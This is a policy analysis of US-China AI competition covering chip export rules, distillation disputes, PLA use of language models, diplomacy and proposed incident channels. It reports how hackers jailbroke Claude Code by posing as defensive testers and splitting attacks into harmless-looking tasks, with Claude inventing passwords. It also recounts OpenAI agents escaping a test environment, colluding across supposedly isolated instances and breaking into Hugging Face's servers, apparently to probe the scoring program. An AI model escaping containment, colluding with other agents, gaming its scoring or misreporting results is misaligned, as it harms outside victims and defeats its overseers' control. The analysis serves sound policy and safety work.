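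The Commerce Department followed in January 2026 with a rule that replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters must show that American customers won't face a shortage, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the volume shipped to China can't exceed half the volume sold to American customers. Buyers must also show they can keep the chips from military users.

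Permission from Washington doesn't guarantee a sale, because Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Chinese customs officers reportedly told import agents in January that H200s weren't allowed in, but the government later approved some purchases by large technology companies. Deliveries are therefore a better measure of chip exports than licences.

A Chinese developer with 30,000 chips running at 40 per cent of their advertised speed would train a model about 6.7 times as fast on H200s as on H20s. The advertised speed is about 989 trillion operations a second for an H200 and 148 trillion for an H20.

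| Training run | 30,000 H20 chips | 30,000 H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| The 2.4-trillion-parameter model (1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | About 110 days | About 17 days |
| A model at China's compute threshold (10²⁶ FLOP) | About 650 days | About 100 days |

Many companies would train a model for 100 days, though few would do so for 650. Large H200 sales could therefore lead to the first Chinese models that meet Beijing's own compute test. Supporters of chip controls can fairly cite this as an example of what the controls prevent. Opponents reply that the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from competition and push developers towards efficient designs, such as the mixture-of-experts model in the example. The controls can have all these effects at once, and the case for them depends partly on how soon Chinese chips become good substitutes.

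Chinese companies also use advanced chips in other countries. Announcement 48 would give automatic licences to companies that move restricted technology to computing centres they build and run abroad, and to chip designers who send their designs to foreign factories. This suggests that the Chinese government knows how much its industry needs overseas computing and foreign chipmaking. American officials, by contrast, have placed new limits on overseas computing. A Chinese developer with a data centre in Malaysia could therefore need a Chinese licence for the model and American permission for the chips.

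### American limits on access to models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went beyond hardware and used an export-control order to limit foreign access to two Anthropic models. Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The department had withdrawn the order by 6 July, when a Shenzhen government trade bulletin listed the withdrawal among the week's main foreign trade measures.

The American order restricted access through hosted services, which China's draft doesn't restrict. The strongest American models are closed, so foreigners normally use them through a hosted service, and a government that wants to keep their abilities within the country has to restrict that service. Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so Beijing has to act before publication. The American method has the advantage of being reversible. The department restored access after less than three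 weeks, whereas a Chinese official who approved a release by mistake couldn't recall the weights.

This method also cuts off foreign defenders along with criminals. A customer that lost access in June had good reason to add a model it could run itself, and the best available ones were Chinese. If the US government uses such orders again, exempting verified defenders would reduce this harm.

Companies also set their own limits. Anthropic already kept Claude out of China, and since September 2025 it has also refused service to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by Chinese companies. Users can get around such rules with false identities and resellers, and American developers say that Chinese laboratories have done so on a very large scale.

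### The distillation dispute

A developer distils a rival's model by sending it many thousands of questions, collecting the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms of service forbid it.

In February 2026, Anthropic made the most detailed accusation, saying that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress that month, and President Trump's science adviser later accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to make K3.

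The Chinese government has called such accusations groundless and an attack on the progress of China's AI industry, without explaining the accounts or giving other figures. A better defence is that distillation can't account for most of what Chinese developers have achieved. If an exchange with Claude produced 2,000 tokens on average (an assumed figure), 16 million exchanges would yield 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 30 trillion in the earlier example. The companies would still have needed their own data, chips and engineers for the rest.

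But small amounts of good data can matter a lot late in training. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, could make much smaller models far better at reasoning. By that standard, the exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would have helped modestly, while those it attributes to MiniMax could have shaped a model's behaviour considerably.

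Anthropic's figures count exchanges, not training examples. Developers also query rivals' models to compare them with their own. Running 45 benchmarks of 1,000 questions five times each would take 225,000 exchanges, so ordinary comparison could explain the number for DeepSeek but is unlikely to explain the numbers for the other two. Only Anthropic has the full logs. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and used the accusation to argue for chip controls. Even so, a company wouldn't need thousands of false accounts just to compare models.

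Defenders of the Chinese companies also point out that American developers trained on other people's writing, often without permission, and that American firms build products on Chinese weights. The first point is a fair charge of inconsistency. The second is weaker, because Chinese developers published those weights under licences that allow this.

An independent laboratory could help settle part of the dispute. An American developer could put rare but harmless patterns in its answers to suspicious accounts and give the laboratory a description of them. The laboratory could then look for the patterns in the next Chinese model. It wouldn't need the Chinese developers' cooperation, because they publish their weights.

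## How to assess the military risk

Supporters of chip controls argue that stronger Chinese models will make China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), more dangerous. This argument often combines three claims that need different evidence: that the models improve the PLA's own work, that they help hackers who serve the Chinese state, and that they make an accidental war more likely. An analyst could reasonably accept one and doubt the others.

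### Grading the evidence

Most public evidence about the PLA comes from research papers and purchasing documents, which people usually write before anyone has a working product.

| Evidence | What it shows | Weight as proof of a working capability |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper or patent application | Someone in a military or defence institute thinks the idea is worth pursuing | Very weak |
| Procurement notice | A unit wants the product and probably has money for it | Weak |
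| Contract award | A supplier has agreed to deliver it | Moderate |
| Acceptance test or pilot | It worked for the buyer at least once | Fairly strong |
| Use in exercises or operations | Units rely on it | Strong |

The best evidence on hacking comes from victims' logs and AI companies' records of what their models did. To assess the risk of accidents, an analyst would want records of military near misses, but armed forces seldom publish these. The case that accidents are a danger therefore depends mostly on how similar civilian systems behave.

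### What the PLA is buying

CSET has done the most to count the PLA's purchases. In a sample of more than 66,000 purchase records from 2020, it found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, or about one in 190.

A later CSET study covered 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organisations, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. Comparing this total with the earlier study's 343 doesn't measure growth, because the samples differ. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines 338 organisations that won multiple contracts. About three-quarters of them reported no state ownership, and these firms won 764 contracts, roughly three each. State-owned companies still lead the market, but the PLA can also buy from the civilian AI industry.

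*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) has the largest sample, with more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA asked for tools to find submarines, track satellites, make and detect deepfakes, and help officers choose targets. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small, many deadlines were three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system, so many of these projects were probably experiments.

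Probasco and her colleagues can't say whether any of the products worked. They had no classified documents, and they don't cite individual requests, partly because the originals are no longer online. Their sample also ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement notices from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a hardware company that the military later barred from procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. Even a contract award can therefore be poor evidence of what the PLA received.

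The documented uses range from office work to weapons:

- By March 2025 the PLA was using DeepSeek in a range of non-combat jobs, according to FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025).
- In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, summarise, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other notices covered control of groups of unmanned vehicles and "psychological attack". McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe all three.
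- Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented an unmanned military vehicle in February 2025 that it said ran on DeepSeek. A manufacturer's demonstration is better evidence than a notice, but it doesn't show that any unit has the vehicle.

Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Cheung and Lau report that some praise its low computing needs, while specialists at an army academy warn that it sometimes produces unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The same specialists call R1 too big for small unmanned vehicles and recommend the "more compact" V3. But R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so the researchers may have confused V3 with one of DeepSeek's smaller models. Such mistakes are a good reason to put military research papers at the bottom of the scale.

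The PLA also uses American models. Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA and Chinese defence companies have very likely built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as on Chinese ones. Baptista reviewed more than 80 papers and patents for *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) and found that researchers had trained military systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, according to McFaul and Bresnick. DeepSeek-70B is a retrained version of Meta's Llama.

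Those models are modest by 2026 standards, and most of the known requests are for work they can do. The capability lag is therefore a poor measure of what the PLA gains. An army that uses a year-old model in hundreds of offices may benefit more than one that has the best model but hardly uses it.

The Pentagon's latest annual report on the PLA adds little on this point. It calls China's military build-up "historic", according to Noury's *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025). But the report, published on 23 December 2025, covers events only up to the start of that year, according to ANI's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026). It therefore misses nearly all of the PLA's work with DeepSeek. AI is also only one part of Chinese military power. One scholar at the US Naval War College counted a new conventional missile that can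 reach Alaska and Hawaii among the report's greatest revelations.

Earlier Pentagon reports describe a Chinese doctrine of using AI to find and strike the weak points in an enemy's networks, sensors and command systems. In April 2026 Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said that the PLA was already using AI to increase its combat power, according to The Washington Times (2026). He sees intelligence that the public doesn't, so his statement deserves some weight, though he didn't identify a fielded system that outsiders could check.

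The PLA is very probably using language models for office and intelligence work. It is testing them for planning and for controlling drones, but there is no good public evidence that it depends on them in combat.

### A cyber range in Anhui

In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province published a notice for a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". McFaul and Bresnick describe the system as a cyber range, which in this case would train people rather than test models. The system had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

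The notice proves that a PLA unit wanted a commercial Chinese model for hacking practice only two months after R1 came out, and that it was interested in attack as well as defence. It doesn't prove that a supplier delivered the range or that the model performed well. DeepSeek may not have known about the project, since a supplier could download the weights. The word "attack" is also ambiguous, because defenders can practise against a simulated attacker.

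The House committees describe a cyber range notice dated 10 July that contains the same two phrases, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The notice may be for a second purchase or the same project advertised again, so an analyst should check before counting it separately. The committees didn't identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. An award notice would strengthen the evidence, and traces of the same software in a real intrusion would strengthen it much more.

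### The Claude espionage campaign

The best-known evidence about state-linked hacking involves an American model. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company said with "high confidence" that the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

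According to Anthropic, the hackers told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers got into a few of the targets. Claude also made things up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

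If those percentages measure staff time, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations, because each would take only 10–20% as much of its time. But Anthropic didn't explain how it measured the work, and routine scanning takes up much of any intrusion. Hackers automated a lot of that scanning long before chatbots existed, and the group relied mainly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools.

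Security researchers also criticised Anthropic for not explaining why it blamed the Chinese state, and for publishing none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let other companies look for the same intruders. They pointed out that Anthropic gains from public alarm because it sells AI for cyber defence and campaigns for AI regulation. These criticisms are fair, especially of the attribution. They are weaker as objections to the account of what Claude did, because Anthropic has the logs and its report that Claude made up passwords makes its own product look bad.

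The case is weak evidence about Chinese models. The hackers may have chosen Claude because it was better, but they may also have used DeepSeek on their own servers, where no company would have seen them. Evidence from American companies' logs makes American models look more prominent in such attacks than they are.

RMF24's *„NYT”: Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA* relays a New York Times report that, in a more recent case, hackers linked to China used a tool called Artex against American systems. Artex automates parts of an attack and lets its users work on many targets at once. China's embassy in Washington said that China opposes hacking and accused others of spreading disinformation for political purposes.

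AI has probably helped Chinese state hackers work faster and attack more targets. It is less clear that AI has given them access to systems they couldn't have reached before. That may change. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model builds complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### How AI could start a crisis

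Nobody has publicly shown that a language model caused a military near miss between China and the United States. The concern is decision-support systems, which collect information and suggest actions to commanders. Probasco and her colleagues found that the PLA wants such systems partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement. Officers who were chosen for their obedience, or who lack combat experience, may find it hard to reject a system's suggestions.

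Some of the systems it requested would predict political crises from news, social media and business data. Suppose that one correctly flags 95 per cent of real preparations for an attack and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. If an enemy really prepares an attack on one day in ten years, the system will produce about 36 false alarms in that time, and the chance that any given alarm is real is

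0.95 / (0.95 + 36.5) ≈ 2.5 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but any warning system for rare events has this problem. A commander who hears that the system is "95 per cent accurate" might take its alarm far too seriously. American officials would also find it harder to send a calming signal if they didn't know how the software would classify it.

Hacking by AI agents is another danger. In 2026, American AI agents broke into real organisations during tests. If a PLA agent broke into an American power company during an exercise, Washington would see an attack by the Chinese military and might not believe it was an accident.

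The tools used in an intrusion can also suggest the wrong country. According to the House committee, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 with a Chinese-made open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download both, so their use doesn't establish the attacker's nationality.

China has the same fear of American models. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber and called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security, according to a Reuters report in Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper. His ministry runs intelligence operations and would probably gain money and authority from a larger security effort, so he isn't neutral. But American testers make similar claims about Mythos, which Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release. If each side expects the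 other's models to find security flaws in its power grid, each has a reason to break into the other's networks first and stay there.

### Rules and declarations

China's civilian AI rules don't cover military use. The filing duty applies only to services for the Chinese public (Sun 2026, *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*), so it doesn't cover a model on a military office network. The Data Security Law also leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Separating civilian and military rules is common elsewhere. For example, the European Union's AI Act also exempts military systems.

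Very little is public about the PLA's own rules. The PLA hasn't published an equivalent of the American Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Cheung and Lau found Chinese defence researchers who recommend that DeepSeek pass military-grade verification and that people keep authority over it. Some also propose watermarks to trace models and stricter login checks, but all of these are only recommendations. Outsiders can't tell whether the PLA tests its systems thoroughly in secret or hardly at all.

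China's diplomatic position is easier to establish. In a 2021 paper for a United Nations weapons conference, China asked countries to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military superiority through AI. In 2024 it joined the United States in saying that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 its deputy ambassador to the UN, Sun Lei, urged caution to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, as Prothom Alo reports.

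China's proposed limits on other weapons are narrow. A Chinese paper of 2022 described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions to be banned, the ban would prohibit almost nothing, because few armies want a weapon they can't stop.

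| International text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action from the military AI summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Not endorsed | Author |
| Blueprint from the Seoul summit, September 2024 | Not endorsed | Endorsed |
| Declaration from the A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |

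None of these texts is legally binding, so China's refusals don't free it from any duty. The refusals do suggest that China became more reluctant as the texts became more specific. By 2026 the United States had stopped signing as well, and only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the declaration.

### The CNAS framework and the equal-gain argument

*Red Lines*, a June 2026 CNAS report, sorts the security risks from Chinese AI into three domains and two ways they reach the United States.

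| Domain | The party-state uses the models itself | The models spread abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic (physical force and hacking) | Better military systems and cyberattacks | Anyone can download a model that helps with attacks |
| Cognitive (information and beliefs) | Censorship, surveillance, influence campaigns and spying | The party's views become part of foreign products |
| Economic and technological | Industrial dominance | Foreign companies depend on Chinese suppliers |

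CNAS wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better. This approach is right for a hospital that has to survive an attack, but it is less helpful for judging how much risk a particular release adds.

Militaries can gain different amounts from the same published weights. Defenders of open release therefore can't show that the military balance is unchanged just by pointing out that Taiwan, India and the United States get Kimi K3 as well as the PLA. An army that needs ten hours to search a day's satellite images might cut that to four with an open model, while an army whose own closed model already does it in three would gain nothing. The benefit also depends on chips, data and training, and on whether a force is allowed to use the model. American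 law has barred the Defense Department from using DeepSeek since December 2025.

The PLA may also get direct help from Chinese AI developers, which other armies can't get by downloading their models. IANS reports that people associated with a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The House committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the two, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits are evidence of contact, but they fall far short of proving that Zhipu built something for the unit.

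However, the objection is right that open release itself probably gives the PLA almost nothing. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the PLA could still obtain their models, while China's rivals and smaller states would lose access. The CNAS framework would be more useful if it separated the effect of publishing weights from the PLA's gain from China's strong AI industry, which could be large.

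### Do weak civilian safeguards matter?

Safeguards hardly matter for the PLA's deliberate use of a model. An army that holds the weights can train the refusals away, which the House committee says costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Recorded Future expects the PLA to prefer models that it has fine-tuned for intelligence work anyway. If Moonshot made K3 refuse every request about hacking, a military laboratory would lose perhaps a few weeks. CNAS similarly blames China's political system for the most serious risks, and missing safeguards for only some of them.

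Safeguards matter more when hackers use a hosted service. Claude's refusals failed in the espionage campaign, but Anthropic detected the activity through monitoring and closed the accounts. Chinese developers could do the same to foreign spies and criminals who use their services, but it is hard to imagine one of them publicly exposing a Chinese state group.

The strongest connection between civilian AI safety and military risk is unreliable behaviour. A military contractor that builds on a civilian model inherits its faults, and retraining may not remove them. CAISI found that DeepSeek's agents were much more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in what they read, and Moonshot warns that K3 may make decisions its user didn't ask for. These faults are expensive nuisances in an office, but in a system that recommends targets, an enemy could plant such instructions,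 and a decision nobody asked for could lead to an attack that no commander intended.

On present evidence, Western governments should want better civilian testing for these faults, though they might hesitate to help with it because it would also make the PLA's systems more dependable. A Chinese military agent that acts without orders is a greater danger to them than one that is slightly better at following orders. When judging military risk, an analyst should therefore give little weight to a model's refusal rate and much more to tests of whether it stays within its instructions.

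## What China and the United States can agree on

China and the United States could probably agree to warn each other about serious AI accidents and to compare how they test models, because neither government would have to reveal much. Limits on training would be far harder to agree on, since each side could check them only by inspecting the other's data centres. In September 2026 the two governments promised more talks and a channel for reporting incidents. By mid-November neither had said publicly who would answer an alert or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

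### The record since 2023

| Date | Step | What it committed the two governments to |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Work with other countries to understand AI risks; no specific duties |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Nothing; no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons; no checks |
| September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit in Washington | Another round of AI talks by November; an incident channel |
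| November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to an American official; nothing in writing |

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England, China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether accidental or deliberate. A smaller group at the summit, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test models before release.

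Officials from the two countries met for a day in Geneva six months later. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The Biden administration left office without holding a second round of talks.

The nuclear statement was more specific, but neither country gave up much by making it, since neither had announced a plan to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. It also does not cover software that informs the decision to launch. A president who orders a launch because an AI system has falsely reported incoming missiles is still formally in control.

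Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, but their teams did not hold their first AI talks until September. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks. The same two men run the trade negotiations, so AI gets senior attention but shares it with tariffs and chips. This link to trade could be a problem for an emergency channel, which has to stay open during disputes. In August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

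### Two accounts of the September summit

The Chinese and US governments both say their presidents agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents, but they present these differently. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) summarise the White House's.

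| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Purpose of the channel | To help calm serious incidents | Not stated |
| What officials stressed | Runaway agents; cyber and biological weapons reaching non-state groups | A path to global governance, with the United Nations at its centre |

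The last row comes from remarks by Bessent and by China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, reported in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua didn't use the new term, and Guo still said "artificial intelligence" two days later. The wording could matter if officials disagree about what the channel covers, because most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and the agents that broke into other companies' servers in 2026 were existing models.

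*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the state broadcaster's social media account 玉渊谭天, sets out a useful agenda for the November talks. It proposes that the two sides define a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Agreeing on the definition may be the hardest part. The commentary also mentions deepfakes that damage public trust, and *anquan* (safety or security) can include political stability, so Chinese officials might want to report content that Americans regard as protected speech.

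### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed a meeting on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

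Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a regional economic summit. Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). He didn't announce any new procedure.

Bessent described a more definite agreement on military AI when he returned to Washington, but his wording varied in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major operation without a human being involved. If a general ordered an air campaign and an AI system then picked each target by itself, that would violate the first version but not the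 last.

The agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It therefore seems best read as a statement of intent that may lead to a written text, perhaps at the leaders' next meeting in Miami in December.

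### China's multilateral track

China would rather settle international AI rules at the United Nations, where every country has a vote in the General Assembly. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in Shanghai in July 2025, covers safety as well as computing infrastructure, open source, data, standards and help for poorer countries. On safety, the plan calls for shared testing, exchange of information about threats, and emergency response. It sets no deadlines and no test that a model would have to pass.

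At the same event, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It has 29 founding members and could help countries without a frontier developer get models, training and computing power. China's commerce ministry has also promised members easier exports. These benefits give poorer countries good reasons to join, but they don't give the organisation any power over what Moonshot or DeepSeek releases.

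Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, so Washington seems unlikely to accept rules written in Shanghai or by the UN General Assembly. The two countries have sometimes cooperated at the UN on easier subjects. In 2024 China co-sponsored a US resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their own AI capabilities.

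China's preference for the UN serves its interests, because it has more support there than in meetings of rich democracies, but the argument for including other countries is sound. An American AI agent or a Chinese open-weight model could harm a bank in Jakarta, and the bank wouldn't receive warnings shared only between Washington and Beijing. The two governments could start with a channel between themselves and pass technical warnings on to other countries' cybersecurity agencies, without waiting for a global institution.

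### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries then cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other two proposals require rivals to take part, including China in the case of cooperation between countries.

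Trump refused to slow down because he thinks China would then pull ahead. He has acknowledged the danger, saying in Shenzhen that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". But Bessent argued after the same trip that America's lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use, and by that reasoning more dangerous Chinese models are a reason to speed up.

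Beijing has rejected a slowdown too. China's developers trail their American rivals and have fewer chips, so a freeze would keep them behind, and China's official safety guidance still puts innovation first. Each government can therefore justify its refusal by pointing to the other's.

People who want fewer rules in America often say that Chinese competition forces American developers to relax their safeguards. Some evidence supports this, including Trump's decision to call off an earlier version of his AI order and the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a rival's release.

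OpenAI's clause applies to any rival, and its closest rivals are American. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, even though Chinese developers were only months behind. Chinese competition has probably affected politicians in Washington more than companies' safety decisions. Better evidence that it affects those decisions would be internal records showing that a company dropped a particular safeguard because of a particular Chinese release.

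### When restraint holds

A simple game shows why each country might race even if both would prefer restraint. Suppose that each quarter the United States and China choose whether to hold back dangerous models or release them as soon as they are ready. The invented payoffs are:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3 each | United States 0, China 5 |
| **United States races** | United States 5, China 0 | 1 each |

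If the two countries choose only once, racing is better for each whatever the other does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. So both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Restraint becomes possible if they choose repeatedly and each stops restraining when it catches the other racing. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each quarter that something unrelated, such as a crisis over Taiwan, ends the arrangement. It then lasts five quarters on average, so a country that keeps its promise expects 5 × 3 = 15. A country that cheats gets 5 a quarter until the other notices, and 1 a quarter after that. If the other notices after *n* quarters, the cheat expects

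25 − 20 × 0.8ⁿ.

| Quarters until the other side notices | Cheat's expected total | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | Restrain |
| 2 | 12.2 | Restrain |
| 3 | 14.8 | Restrain, just |
| 4 | 16.8 | Cheat |

With these numbers, the agreement holds if cheating is detected within nine months and fails if detection takes a year. The calculation does not include trust between the leaders.

Inspections can't make every agreement hold, though. If mutual restraint kept China in second place and was worth only 1 per quarter to it, China would lose nothing by racing, however quickly the United States noticed. The United States would have to offer something else, such as access to chips.

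Fear of accidents can help both countries hold back. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because a country that rushes may be harmed by its own runaway model. Then neither country wants to race while the other holds back, and each will hold back as long as it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Reports of real accidents could move both governments towards that view of the danger.

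The game treats each country as one player, but each has several competing companies. A government that signs an agreement also has to make its developers keep it.

### Four possible agreements

The practical questions are what each side would have to reveal and how soon the other would notice cheating.

| Agreement | What each side reveals | How cheating would show | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
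| Incident notice | What happened, how to recognise it and whether it has stopped | Victims' logs; leaks; nothing, if the accident stays inside a laboratory | Good |
| Shared test methods | Tasks, scoring and test conditions | Outsiders repeat the tests, if they can get the model | Good for harmless tests |
| Limits on dangerous releases | Test results before release | Quickly for open weights; less easily for hosted models | Possible, as parallel national rules |
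| Limits on training | Chips, data centres and records of what they ran | Slowly and uncertainly | Poor |

### What the Hugging Face intrusion would have required

The July 2026 intrusion is a good test case for an incident channel because it was serious, nobody ordered it, and for days nobody knew who was responsible. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers, where they remained from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

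OpenAI and METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, each published a technical report in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

If the victim had been a Chinese company, its engineers would have seen a fast, coordinated attack coming from America, and officials in Beijing might well have suspected the American government. If the channel carried only confirmed reports from the responsible developer, it would have carried nothing until nine days after the attack began. The channel therefore needs to let a victim ask about an attack before anyone knows who is responsible.

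A useful first message from Beijing would have contained:

- the time of the intrusion and the kind of system affected
- technical traces, such as internet addresses and the malicious dataset the agents used to get in
- which passwords and access keys the intruders had taken, described without sending the keys themselves
- whether the attack was still going on
- the name of an engineer whom the other side could reach at any hour.

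American officials would then have had to ask every large developer to check its agents' activity against those traces. This is the difficult part, because OpenAI evidently didn't notice at first that its own test had gone wrong. The US government would need either a law requiring companies to check and reply quickly or an advance agreement with them. China would need the same. Its planning ministry has said that developers should disclose incidents but hasn't yet required them to.

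Washington's reply should have said whether the agents were American, whether anyone had ordered the attack, whether the developer had stopped the agents, and how Washington knew. Later messages could correct mistakes and explain the cause. METR's finding about the scoring program would have been valuable, since an agent that cheats in a test alarms a foreign government much less than one looking for military secrets.

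The message wouldn't need to include OpenAI's weights or training methods. It also shouldn't describe an unpatched software flaw in enough detail for someone to exploit it, because each government has hackers who would want to. Hugging Face's full log would have been too much for a first alert, but its engineers could have extracted the important traces.

A government that hacked a foreign company on purpose could also use a channel like this to claim that an AI agent had escaped. The victim should therefore ask for the agent's logs and compare them with its own server records. A spy agency could forge the agent's logs, but would find it hard to invent thousands of entries that matched the victim's records.

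The channel's usefulness would depend on its reporting threshold. If "serious" meant deaths or damage to a power grid, the Hugging Face intrusion wouldn't have qualified. A better rule would require an alert within 24 hours when an AI agent appears to have entered a system in the other country without permission, or when a developer can't confirm that an escaped agent has stopped. The 24 hours should start when the victim or the developer finds the intrusion. If they started when someone identified the agent, they would have started on 20 July in the Hugging Face case.

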